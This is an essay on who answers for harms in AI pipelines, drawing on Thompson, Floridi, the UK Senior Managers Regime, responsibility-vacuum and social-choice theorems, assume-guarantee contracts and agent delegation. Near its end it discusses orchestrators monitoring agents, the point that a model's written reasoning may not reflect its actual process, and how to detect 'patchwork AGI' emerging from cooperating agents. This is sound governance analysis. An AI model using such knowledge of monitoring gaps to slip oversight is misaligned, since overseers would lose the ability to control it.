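|---|---|---|---|
| A letter gives the wrong dose and the patient falls ill | Integrator and makers of defective components | Provider and deployer, if the system is high-risk | Does not apply |
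| Two fair hiring tests together exclude one group | Excluded | Provider and deployer, from December 2027 | Employer, and possibly the vendor |
| A benefits system misreads an income and rejects the claim | Excluded | Provider and deployer, from December 2027 | Does not apply |
| An insurer sends a renewal offer and rejects a claim on the same morning | Excluded | Probably nobody | Does not apply |

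The benefits applicant can usually appeal. A successful appeal corrects one decision, but it may not make anyone repair the system that misread the form, and it does nothing for applicants who do not appeal.

The insurance customer is in a weaker position, because neither service gave a wrong answer. If the contract allowed the insurer to reject the claim, the customer may have no legal complaint, despite wasting a morning on the telephone. Thousands of customers could have the same experience without any of them losing enough to justify suing. The insurer could make a manager responsible for such contradictions, but these laws do not require it to.

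## Can someone own the result without directing every component?

A manager could answer for the insurer's contradictory letters without running either service or reading every letter. The manager would need to know that the two services can disagree, and have the power to make both teams use the same definitions. Philosophers and regulators have proposed several ways to assign someone this responsibility.

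### Overseers who answer for the structure

When a harm is greater than all the individual faults behind it combined, Thompson would also hold people responsible for how the organisation is designed. Many disasters come from an organisation's structure or its relations with other organisations, and people can change a structure once they have seen its effects.

Looking for whoever designed the structure leads back to the problem of many hands, because a design usually results from many decisions over many years. Some of the designers have left, and others lacked either knowledge of a defect or the power to fix it. Thompson therefore focuses mainly on assigning responsibility for the future. Investigators first separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The organisation then appoints overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect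 this job and a disaster follows, they are to blame for the neglect, even if many other people contributed to the disaster.

A hospital's overseer would be responsible for making sure that someone compares the dose in the finished letter with the dose the doctor dictated, and that the hospital tests the whole system again when a supplier updates its model. The overseer would not be responsible for each wrong letter.

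Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, because people who act under pressure or in ignorance have an excuse. But the two requirements conflict. Overseers need to know about bad habits that have not yet caused trouble, which they learn about mostly from years inside the organisation and from friends there. The person who knows most about the hospital's letters may be the engineer who connected the services. Someone from another hospital would find it easier to criticise that engineer's work, but might take months to learn where the system tends to fail.

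Thompson's first case is the commission that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its ten members decided not to blame individuals, and one of its leaders later said that a list of culprits would have blown the commission apart. Thompson finds this political calculation understandable, but he thinks it weakened the commission's advice. The most prominent failure the commission identified was a "failure of imagination", which does not specify which job to redesign.

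Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had less access to the president under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. Clarke accused Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, of not taking the terrorist threat seriously. If Clarke was right, the fault might have lain with Rice or with his office's place in the hierarchy. The remedy depends on which it was, so investigators have to find out who decided what, even if they do not want to punish anyone. The 9/11 Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director to coordinate the intelligence agencies. The government created the post but never gave the director enough control over budgets and staff to do the job.

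The second case is the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. The agency that regulated offshore drilling also promoted it, and the government later split the agency into three. That removed one conflict of interest, but the people who know enough to regulate drilling still tend to come from the industry. Thompson therefore favours adding a citizens' advisory council, whose members would care more about the people a spill would harm and be more willing to challenge the experts. He divides the work between two bodies because he does not expect any single body to be both fully independent and fully informed.

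The third case is the financial crisis that began in 2007. Credit rating agencies had given their highest ratings to some very risky securities, and the banks selling those securities chose and paid the agencies. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board to choose which agency rated each new security of this kind. The board would have chosen agencies by their competence and past performance, without checking the ratings itself. This is close to owning a pipeline's results without doing any component's work.

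The obvious objection is that overseers add to the number of hands, which Thompson calls ironic. They also need overseers of their own, who need overseers in turn. He replies that the new people would have one precisely defined job and no conflicting interests. He also argues that two bodies at the same level, with rules about which has priority, would not need a third above them, and that the rating board would not repeat the agencies' work. His reply addresses duplication better than it addresses who would notice if the board did its job badly. It is also impossible to judge from these cases how well such overseers perform. Congress dropped the board from the final law, and it had failed to pass a bill requiring citizens' councils beyond the region where one was set up after an earlier spill in Alaska.

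### Everyone responsible by default

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) would start by making everyone involved an owner of the result. He is concerned with harms that arise when morally neutral actions combine, as can happen when two services write dates differently. Nobody intends these harms, so nobody can be held responsible for them if we judge people only by their intentions.

Floridi adapts a method for training neural networks, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. Applied to people, it works like this:

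1. Identify the harm.
2. Identify everyone whose actions helped to cause it.
3. Hold each of them fully and equally responsible by default, whatever they intended. Anyone who can show that they were not involved is released.
4. Change what they do, through rules, incentives or social pressure.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

Holding everyone responsible is meant to prevent harm, and it works best when it never has to be applied. If everyone knows in advance that they will all be held responsible, and knows that the others know it too, each has a reason to be careful and to restrain the rest.

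Floridi's main example is a Dutch traffic rule that lets at most two cyclists ride side by side. In 1948 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that when a third joins them, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. Cyclists therefore have to avoid both joining a pair and being joined by a third rider.

The same court had decided a similar case differently in 1931. Up to three boats could moor side by side on the river Merwede, and a fourth had tied up alongside them. The court held only the fourth responsible, because moving the other three would have been much harder.

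Floridi's method can change behaviour only if contributors know the rule and can act on it, by working differently, leaving or putting pressure on others. He accepts that some artificial agents could take part, if they regulate their own actions, interact with others and learn from the results. A translation service that does not learn from what happens to the letters it translates would not qualify, so the responsibility would fall on the people and companies around it.

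The strongest objection is that this is unfair to people who meant no harm and could not have prevented it. Floridi replies that some responsibility is tragic, and people sometimes have to answer for what they brought about through bad luck. In other cases, he says, the advance warning lets people adjust, which makes up for at least part of the unfairness.

But a warning helps only those who can act on it. Cyclists can see who is riding beside them, while a transcription company may not know that another company will translate its text. Under Floridi's default, the company that correctly shortened the overdosed patient's letter would be fully responsible, even though it had nothing of its own to correct. Suppliers like this resemble the three moored boats, and the integrator resembles the fourth because it created the combination and can most easily change it.

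Floridi leaves room for such differences. He suggests that responsibility could vary with a person's ability to avoid the harm, and he concedes that a successful executive can resign over a bad policy more easily than a young employee can. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that calling responsibility "distributed" does not settle how to distribute it. After all these adjustments, little remains of the equal shares. Starting from equal shares is still useful because contributors then have to explain why they should answer for less, and they usually hold the evidence.

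Floridi also expects that when more people are responsible, one of them is more likely to call for caution. But each of ten suppliers might instead rely on the other nine to check, and he offers no data on which effect is stronger. He acknowledges that the rule could make people too cautious, and suggests incentives and something like insurance to encourage reasonable risks. In a market for components, the most careful suppliers might be the first to stop selling to hospitals.

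Some of the unfairness comes from treating responsibility as a single thing. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes separating compensation, criminal punishment, damage to a career and public disapproval, and assigning them to different parties. Several companies could share the cost of compensating a patient, as they do under joint and several liability, and one manager at the hospital could lose their job for failing to test the system.

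### A named manager at a bank

Parliament introduced the Senior Managers Regime after the financial crisis. Since 2016, it has required each senior manager at a British bank to have a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. They can be at fault for a failure they did not directly cause, but the failure does not by itself prove it.

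The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes a case that resembles a pipeline with many suppliers. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, was moving from its former owner's computer systems to a new platform. It hired SABIS, the technology subsidiaries of its Spanish parent, to build and run the platform. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts.

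Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. The risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make the bank's services unstable. TSB moved its customers over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches were affected. Some of the problems lasted for months.

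The immediate causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined Abarca £81,620 after a settlement discount. The fine was for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that SABIS was ready, not for the faults themselves.

SABIS had sent Abarca a letter two and a half weeks before the move, expressing confidence in the platform and referring to assurances it had received or expected from its most important suppliers. Some of these assurances stated what the suppliers hoped to do, and the suppliers had attached caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He told the board in one paragraph of a 972-page memorandum that the letter was reliable, but the board never received the letter. He also failed to have SABIS's abilities formally reassessed after trouble with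 services TSB had moved earlier, including its mobile app and cash machines.

None of this would have required Abarca to inspect the work of 85 suppliers. He needed to know how much TSB could find out about SABIS's supply chain, and to question assurances he could not verify. He also needed the power to ask for a delay. He had that power, and had already been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017.

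Before joining TSB, Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he presumably knew the supplier well. The PRA blamed the bank's poor oversight on its overreliance on a supplier in the same group. Thompson's conflict between knowledge and independence can therefore arise between companies as well as inside one.

*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises an objection to assigning responsibility by position. Networks of companies often have no clear hierarchy, so it is hard to decide in advance who is in command. The TSB case suggests naming someone at the organisation that uses the system. Abarca did not command the 85 suppliers, but TSB could decide whether to depend on them. This works where a regulator can require it, and would be much harder with an orchestrator that anonymous users run on the open internet.

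### How often the regime punishes anyone

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has published the results of its investigations into senior managers. The table combines the FCA's figures for the first five years with later figures for cases it closed between January 2022 and partway through 2024.

| Result for the senior manager | 2016 to 2020 | 2022 to 2024 |
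|---|---|---|
| Fine or public censure | 1 | 2 |
| Ban | 1 | 0 |
| Written undertaking to do or stop doing something | 1 | 0 |
| No formal action | 15 | 28 |

Only five of these 48 cases ended in formal action. The second column leaves out two cases in which the FCA dropped the possible breaches of the regime during the investigation. "No formal action" includes cases with too little evidence and cases the FCA handled less formally. The PRA, which fined Abarca, brings its own cases. The law firm Ashurst later reported seven new FCA investigations into senior managers, including three chief executives.

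A low number of penalties could mean that managers have become more careful, that the FCA has been reluctant to act, or that a failure to take reasonable steps is difficult to prove. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how similar firms behaved with and without named managers.

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) provides weaker evidence. After ten years of the regime, ministers concluded that several of its detailed legal requirements add paperwork without improving how firms behave. They plan to keep individual accountability but remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation and let regulators set their own. The government and regulators want to halve the burden of the whole regime, which also covers staff below senior managers.

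Ministers relied partly on 58 responses to a consultation, many of them from financial firms and their trade associations, which have an interest in lighter rules. Firms complained that they had to revise a statement whenever someone provided temporary cover or a reporting line changed. Other respondents said the statements made responsibilities clear and the legal requirements stopped firms from diluting them. Some also warned that having fewer senior roles could leave risks without an owner or overload the remaining managers. Several firms said the regime put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. This suggests that people take the personal risk seriously, but not that customers are any safer. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill to loosen the requirements was at committee stage in the House of Lords.

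The regime applies to AI too, but it is unclear how much a manager has to understand. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The law firm HCR Law asks whether a manager can decide how to use a tool after learning only its general principles. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, thinks earlier cases about migrating computer systems partly answer this, because they imply that managers must carefully consider what a new AI tool is for.

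### Authority and capacity

Software companies face the same question when AI agents write code faster than people can read it. Automated checks test each change, and then a person approves it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this approval can become meaningless even when everyone follows the procedure.

They define two conditions for owning a decision. Authority is the formal right to make it, whether or not the person understands it. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what happened to those inputs and how the result could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the original material as well as on expertise. For a decision D and any person or other entity E, the definition is:

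Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A responsibility vacuum occurs when a decision is made and nobody has both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. This differs from a responsibility void, in which everyone who contributed has a good excuse. A reviewer with too much to read may have a good excuse, but the manager who set the workload may not.

Suppose a hospital produces 600 letters a day, and a doctor needs six minutes to compare each one with the recording and the patient's notes. The doctor can properly check 80 letters in an eight-hour day, but signing all 600 leaves only 48 seconds for each. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that when the number of decisions needing approval each day exceeds the number a reviewer can properly check by a large enough factor, which varies between workplaces, checking gives way to "ritual review", in which reviewers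 still sign but no longer understand what they are signing. They add that more automated checks can make this worse, because busy reviewers look at the list of passed tests instead of the work itself.

They describe three ways out:

- Slow the system down until people can keep up.
- Make someone responsible for the results of whole batches or the whole system, instead of for individual decisions.
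- Let the system act without individual approval, and treat what it does as the organisation's liability. This leaves individual decisions without an owner, but stops pretending otherwise.

The argument is conceptual, and Romanchuk and Bondar write that it needs no empirical validation. That is fair for the arithmetic, since for any fixed H there is some larger G. But they have no data on how many organisations have reached that point, whether understanding collapses suddenly, as they say, or declines gradually, or whether extra checks draw attention away from the work. Even if they do, the checks may catch more mistakes than the distracted reviewers miss. The hospital could also close the gap, at considerable expense, by hiring seven more doctors to read letters, but the gap is harder to close for a software company that can multiply its agents at will.

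Someone can own the whole system because the owner makes different decisions from the reviewer. The owner decides whether the hospital should use the system, for which letters and with which checks. Suppose a manager has 80 randomly chosen letters checked properly each day, or 400 over five days. If 2 per cent of all letters contain a serious error, the checks should find about eight. If an update raises the rate to 5 per cent, they should find about 20, and the manager can suspend the system without having read the other 2,600 letters.

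Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. A mistake that affects one letter in 10,000 would occur about every 17 days but turn up in the sample only about every 125 days. If such a mistake could kill someone, the manager should have a person review every letter about the most dangerous drugs, however low the overall error rate.

### Owner or scapegoat?

The strongest objection to naming anyone is that organisations will name someone expendable. The hospital could then choose before an accident who will take the blame, making a moral crumple zone official policy. The authority-and-capacity test helps detect this because people can apply it on the day of the appointment.

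| Person at the hospital | Authority | Capacity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who signs 600 letters a day | Can reject a letter, but cannot change the system | 48 seconds for each letter | A scapegoat if blamed for the system |
| Engineer who maintains the connections | Cannot suspend the system | Understands how it fails | An adviser who should report problems |
| Director who signed the contracts | Can suspend the system | Receives no error reports | An owner in title only |
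| Safety manager who receives the sample results | Can suspend the system | Has the results, time and expert help | An owner |

The director could have asked for error reports, so remaining uninformed is no excuse. The doctor, however, can get more time only if someone with authority agrees. A system that fails the capacity test lacks a proper owner, but people may still be to blame.

Abarca meets the test for an owner. He had a large say in when the move took place, and he knew that TSB might not see enough of the risks from SABIS's suppliers. He could have asked for better evidence or told the board that he did not have it. The board also had to judge whether the bank was ready, and naming Abarca did not relieve anyone else of responsibility. The PRA and FCA together fined TSB itself £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

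Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber car in Tempe, passes the test only for her own task. She could not own the safety of the whole system because she had no authority over the software or the staffing. The Director of National Intelligence, by contrast, was responsible for coordinating the agencies but had too little power over them.

One weakness of Romanchuk and Bondar's definition is that it treats authority as a formal right, which people cannot always use safely. If the hospital's safety manager expects to be fired for suspending a system that saves money, the manager may leave it running despite having the right to stop it and understanding why it should stop. To have a real owner, the hospital would also have to let someone other than the budget holder decide whether the safety manager keeps the job.

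## Does having a single owner require an integrating agent?

The hospital's safety manager can own the letter system without comparing any doses or adjusting any of the three services. An opponent of this arrangement might argue that the owner has to be an integrating agent, which fits the components together itself, sees the whole and has the power to change it. The argument would run like this:

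1. A pipeline has a single owner only if one party is responsible for every aspect of its result.
2. A party can be responsible for every aspect only if it controls the result completely.
3. To answer for the result, the owner must also be able to give a consistent account of it, which takes a single mind or organisation that combines what the components produce.
4. A party with complete control and one consistent view is an integrating agent.

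A theorem about responsibility seems to support the claim about control, and a theorem about voting seems to support the claim about consistency.

### Voids, fragmentation and dictators

Braham and van Hees proved that if a procedure never leaves a responsibility void and never fragments responsibility, one participant, whom they call a dictator, can force any outcome.

The proof treats an outcome as a bundle of features. In one example, an economics department is choosing between Alice and Ben, who study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but is not responsible for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the new colleague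 being a man, but not for his field. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the appointment.

The theorem uses these definitions:

- A feature is a set of possible outcomes that includes the actual one but not all of them. "The department hired a man" is the set {Ben, Charlie}.
- A person is responsible for a feature if their action was a cause of it under the NESS test, and another action would have been less likely to make them a cause of it.
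- A procedure is complete if, whatever people do, someone is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- A procedure is uniform if everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.
- A procedure is dictatorial if one person can bring about each possible outcome, whatever the others do.

The theorem is that every complete and uniform procedure is dictatorial.

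Braham and van Hees also describe a game with three players and three possible outcomes. Suppose the players are managers deciding whether to cancel, postpone or launch a new letter system. Under the game's rules, the system is cancelled if any manager chooses to cancel it. If nobody chooses to cancel but someone chooses to postpone, it is postponed. It is launched only if all three choose to launch. Any manager can force a cancellation, but none can force a postponement or a launch, so there is no dictator. Each manager is certain that the other two will choose to launch.

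| Choices | Feature of the outcome | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose to launch | Launched | All three |
| | Not cancelled | All three |
| | Not postponed | All three |
| One postpones, two choose to launch | Postponed | The one who postponed |
| | Not launched | The one who postponed |
| | Not cancelled | All three |

When all three managers choose to launch, responsibility is uniform, because any of them could have cancelled or postponed instead. When one unexpectedly postpones, responsibility is fragmented. The other two could have cancelled, so they share responsibility for the system not being cancelled. They are not responsible for the postponement, because they had every reason to think that choosing to launch would not contribute to one.

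Braham and van Hees illustrate fragmentation with a player who chooses x, and hold the other two responsible only for the rejection of y. Their causal test does not support this, because choosing x was enough by itself to reject y. The kind of fragmentation they describe does occur if the player chooses y instead.

The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices produces a void or fragmentation, and people may never make those choices. If the managers always agree to launch, their responsibility will never fragment in practice. The theorem also requires at least three possible outcomes and covers only individuals, not companies or other groups.

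It counts nearly every feature as relevant, even whether the person hired is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof does not need every feature, so the voids are unlikely to all be trivial. They leave open which features it does need. They also assume that the action most likely to make someone a cause of a feature is the least likely to make them a cause of its absence. A referee pointed out that it may be hard to establish when this is true.

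Braham and van Hees set aside formal roles and offices, which is the most important limit on applying their work to ownership. They ask what people are responsible for because of how they acted in a single decision. An owner instead answers for a result because of the position they hold, as Carlos Abarca did at TSB. An organisation can create that position without giving anyone the power to force every outcome.

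### The power to stop a system

Someone who can stop a pipeline is not a dictator in this sense. Naumov and Tao give the example of launching a Minuteman nuclear missile. The US president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, too far for one officer to turn both. Each of the three people can therefore prevent a launch without being able to force one.

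Under Naumov and Tao's strict test, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever others did. If the missile is launched, the president and both officers are all responsible. If it is not launched, nobody is responsible, even if the country was under attack and the president refused to respond. This is because the president could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

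The safety manager at the hospital is in a similar position. The manager can make sure that no letter goes out but cannot guarantee a correct one, because that depends on the three services. The power to suspend the system is enough to make the manager responsible for harm from a wrong letter. If the manager suspends the system and a patient misses a treatment because no letter arrived, nobody is responsible under the strict test. The manager might be responsible under Braham and van Hees's test, because leaving the system on would have made a correct letter more likely.

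A dictator need not integrate anything. A doctor who can throw away the software's letter and write another can ensure that the patient gets a correct letter, a wrong one or none. That makes the doctor a dictator over the letter, even if the doctor has never heard of the three services. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a committee. Under the strict test, the dean is always responsible, even after passing it to the committee.

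Naumov and Tao show that when there are three or more possible outcomes, a procedure can avoid responsibility voids without a dictator. In their example, one participant can block any particular outcome but cannot force any of them. An owner with this kind of power could be responsible for whatever happened without being able to choose the result.

### Living with fragmentation

Braham and van Hees conclude that fragmentation is easier to accept than dictators or voids. They find fragmentation reasonable when people have different roles, but more troubling when people have the same role in one organisation. The companies behind a pipeline mostly have different roles.

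In the case of the overdosed patient, the doctor dictated 15 milligrams every second day, an average of 7.5 milligrams a day. The transcription error alone would have raised this to 25 milligrams a day, and the translation error alone to 15. Together they raised it to 50. If both companies could reasonably have avoided their errors, the transcription company is responsible for the size of each dose and the translation company for how often the patient took it. Both are responsible for the patient taking more than six times the intended amount, because neither error alone would have caused that.

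Fragmentation makes it harder to tell how much blame each party deserves. Someone has to decide whether the wrong amount was worse than the wrong frequency, and each company has a reason to dispute the answer. Jiang (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, notes that a person who makes a decision alone is the only one responsible for it, but a hospital that buys its services from three companies cannot arrange for one party to decide alone.

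If the hospital names one owner, the patient can ask that person for an explanation and stay out of the hospital's dispute with its suppliers. A system can therefore have a single owner even when responsibility for it is fragmented, and that is when a single owner is most useful.

### Can the owner give a consistent account?

An owner who gives contradictory explanations is not answering for the result. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why groups struggle to be consistent. It describes a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending.

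Suppose the party can afford either policy alone, but both together would require cuts elsewhere. A third of the members want both policies and accept the cuts. Another third want only the tax cut, and the rest want only the defence spending. Two-thirds of the party therefore vote for the tax cut, two-thirds for the defence spending and two-thirds against cuts elsewhere. Each member's views are consistent, but the party has made three promises that it cannot keep together.

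List and Pettit proved that changing the voting system will not solve the problem if the new system resembles majority voting too closely. Their theorem applies when two or more people judge at least two separate claims and also judge whether both are true. No procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers if it also meets these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent.
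- It gives everyone equal weight.
- It decides each claim only from people's answers about that claim, and uses the same rule for every claim.

A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. It could let one member decide everything, which gives up equal weight. It could also settle some questions first and derive the remaining answers from them. For example, the party might adopt a rule that its earlier promises are binding, so that by September the cuts follow automatically. This makes the party consistent without putting anyone in charge.

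The hospital software that recommended sending an unstable patient home worked the same way, deriving its advice from the majority's answer on each criterion. A fixed rule can therefore make a system's answers consistent without an integrating agent, though those answers may still be wrong.

The theorem applies directly to only some pipelines, because most components do not vote on the same questions. An insurer's renewal and claims services contradict each other because they define an active customer differently, and no voting rule would fix that.

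### Which agent has to be consistent?

List and Pettit also connect consistency with accountability. A group that has to justify itself to its members or to outsiders will want each decision to be consistent with the others. In later work, they treat some groups that reason this way as agents in their own right.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent must have beliefs about how things are, have goals, and be able to act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. List's test is whether we must treat something as an agent to explain its behaviour. Firms and states pass, because economists and political scientists explain much of what these organisations do in terms of beliefs and goals. A random collection of pedestrians fails, and so do workers who go on strike together, because the strike can be explained by what each worker wants.

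By this test, the hospital is an agent and its letter system probably isn't. An engineer can explain a wrong letter by checking each service in turn, and would learn little more by supposing the whole system wanted something. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a group can bear responsibility beyond that of its members if it is also a moral agent. The hospital could then answer for the letters as an organisation, even if no single employee understood the whole system.

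The hospital's managers would still have to reason consistently about its safeguards. They might leave a dose check out of the software because doctors read every letter, and later give doctors less time to read because the software is so reliable. Each decision would rely on a safeguard that the other had removed. Uber made a similar mistake when it relied on an operator whom it had left alone in the car. To avoid this, the managers must compare their own decisions, which they can do without directing any of the services.

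AI systems can also be agents by List's test. List would have regulators let them make high-stakes decisions on their own only if engineers have made them moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring AI systems to be moral agents is too onerous. He adds that liability transfers work only by applying independently justified norms of group responsibility, so AI needs no special rule.

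A transcription service is far from being a moral agent, and List accepts that many limited systems are best seen as tools. For a pipeline of such tools, the practical question is which person or organisation takes on the liability. Da Silva's reply suggests that the hospital should answer for the software for much the same reasons that it answers for its staff's work.

### Integration before the system runs

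Neither theorem shows that fitting the components together requires a single agent. Engineers can do much of this work in advance with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output if the assumption is true.

Suppose one service reads a child's weight from a medical record, and another uses the weight to calculate a dose of medicine.

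| Service | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | The record contains a recent weight and its unit | The child's weight in kilograms, up to 150 |
| Dose | The child's weight in kilograms, up to 100 | A dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram |

The services fit together only if the dose service can accept every output the weight service may produce. Here they do not, because the weight service could pass on a weight of 120 kilograms. An engineer can see this from the contracts alone, before the system has treated anyone. If the weight service sends any child over 100 kilograms to a nurse instead, the connection becomes safe.

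A₁ and G₁ are what the weight service assumes and guarantees, and A₂ and G₂ are the same for the dose service. If G₁ implies A₂, then A₁ implies G₂, which means that as long as the record is in order, every dose the system calculates is 15 milligrams per kilogram. A child who weighs 20 kilograms gets 300 milligrams. If the weight service had guaranteed only a number, it could have passed on the weight in pounds, and the same child would have got 660 milligrams. Comparing the contracts would also have revealed this error, since a number need not be in kilograms.

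Checking these contracts doesn't require understanding how either service works or having any power over its supplier. The suppliers can write the contracts, a program can compare them, and an engineer can deal with the mismatches. This divides the integrating function among several people and programs.

Contracts leave some problems unsolved. Developers can rarely guarantee that a trained model's output is always right. If the weight service is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the dose service's contract does not cover those cases.

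Some properties of the whole do not follow from guarantees about the parts. The coding and writing tests described earlier could each have equal pass rates across groups, and an employer that requires both could still exclude everyone in one group.

Guarantees can also be circular. Suppose the dose service guarantees safe doses if a second service removes dangerous prescriptions, and the second service guarantees to remove them if the doses it receives are safe. If both fail, neither has broken its contract, because each guarantee applied only if the other was met.

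Finally, a contract covers only what someone thought to include. If it requires only that a dose be right for a child's weight, a dose can meet it and still be dangerous for a child with kidney disease. Someone has to decide what the whole system must achieve, and the owner can be held to that decision.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a related rule for AI agents, called contract-first decomposition. An agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent divides the task into smaller ones until each can be verified with an available test.

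Dividing a question into checkable parts works well when correct parts add up to a correct whole, as in many mathematical proofs, but less well for deciding whether a patient can go home. An agent could check facts about the patient's temperature, medicines and help at home, but someone would still have to judge whether those facts were enough.

### Integration while the system runs

An orchestrator can catch some problems that the designers missed. In the centralised version that Tomašev and colleagues describe, one agent tracks every task and each other agent's abilities and progress. If an agent stops responding or its work fails a check, the orchestrator can cancel the task and give it to another agent. If the task is important and its effects are irreversible, the orchestrator should stop it or call a person.

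An orchestrator often sees much less of how the work gets done. It may see only the inputs and outputs of another company's service. Even if it can read a model's written reasoning, that reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer.

A single owner may see even less of its suppliers' suppliers than of its suppliers. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. A has no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B check C's work and send A a signed report, which might say that C finished the task with a quality score of 0.87. The signature proves that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it, but not that the score is right, so A also needs a reason to trust B's checking, such as a certificate from an independent body.

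If a central orchestrator fails, everything that depends on it may stop. It can also become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows, which Tomašev and colleagues compare to the limit on how many workers one manager can supervise. They prefer markets in which agents bid for tasks and agree in advance on a backup in case one fails. Markets avoid the bottleneck, but they may leave nobody with a view of the whole system.

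Components could also do more of the checking themselves. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, a misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that is permitted but ambiguous, or to ask a person about it, much as a benefits clerk might query a weekly income of £31,000.

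Companies have so far had limited need for an AI integrator. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and other businesses in 2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that divide work among helpers. In some customer service systems, one agent passes a query and its full context to a specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. The people who design the handoff do most of the integrating. These consultations covered a small part of a fast-changing market at one point in time.

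Reid and colleagues also argue that some failures belong to no single agent, so an organisation has to govern the system as a whole. An organisation that controls every agent can do this through its own staff and rules, without an AI system in charge.

A safety manager who arranges for all these checks is an integrating agent in at most a weak sense. If reading sample results counts as a view of the whole, and being able to suspend the system counts as the power to change it, then nearly every real owner comes close to being one. The opponent's argument needs the stronger claim that the owner must personally fit the components together. The manager only has to make sure that someone does, and to have the authority and capacity to act when nobody has.

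### An owner for every agent

Several recent proposals would make it possible to trace any AI agent to a person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation. Ownership ties an agent to the human who is responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to do something. For example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 during a set period. When the period ends, the agent loses the right to trade, but Alice still owns the agent.

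*Overlaying Governance* (2026) deals with agents that delegate part of their authority to other agents. A person could limit how many times this happens, allow it only in a certain region, or require several people to approve it. The system would check these limits whenever an agent tried to act. It would mainly restrict which resources the agent can reach, because restricting everything an agent might do is much harder.

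These measures give each agent an owner, but they do not automatically control the agents' combined result. Suppose Alice's agent hires five others and gives each of them permission to trade up to $50,000. None has more authority than Alice's agent had, but together they can trade $250,000. Preventing this requires one limit that all five share and something that tracks their total trades. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the general problem and want organisations to verify that many separate permissions remain safe when combined.

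A record of permissions also leaves out much of what an investigator would need. Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence for reconstructing and judging an automated decision. By his analysis, systems that follow fixed rules can fully supply five of them, while systems of agents that delegate to one another can fully supply none without changes to how they keep records. He reached these figures by reasoning about types of system, not by testing real ones.

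### General ability from limited agents

If enough limited agents work together, the result could be as capable as one very general system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility patchwork AGI and cite Drexler's AI services as a precedent. In their example, none of four agents could produce a financial report alone. The agent that gets the request has a second find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then writes the report itself.

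Patchwork AGI could develop gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, because agents could find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice when patchwork AGI emerged. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, or that form stable and unusually busy connections.

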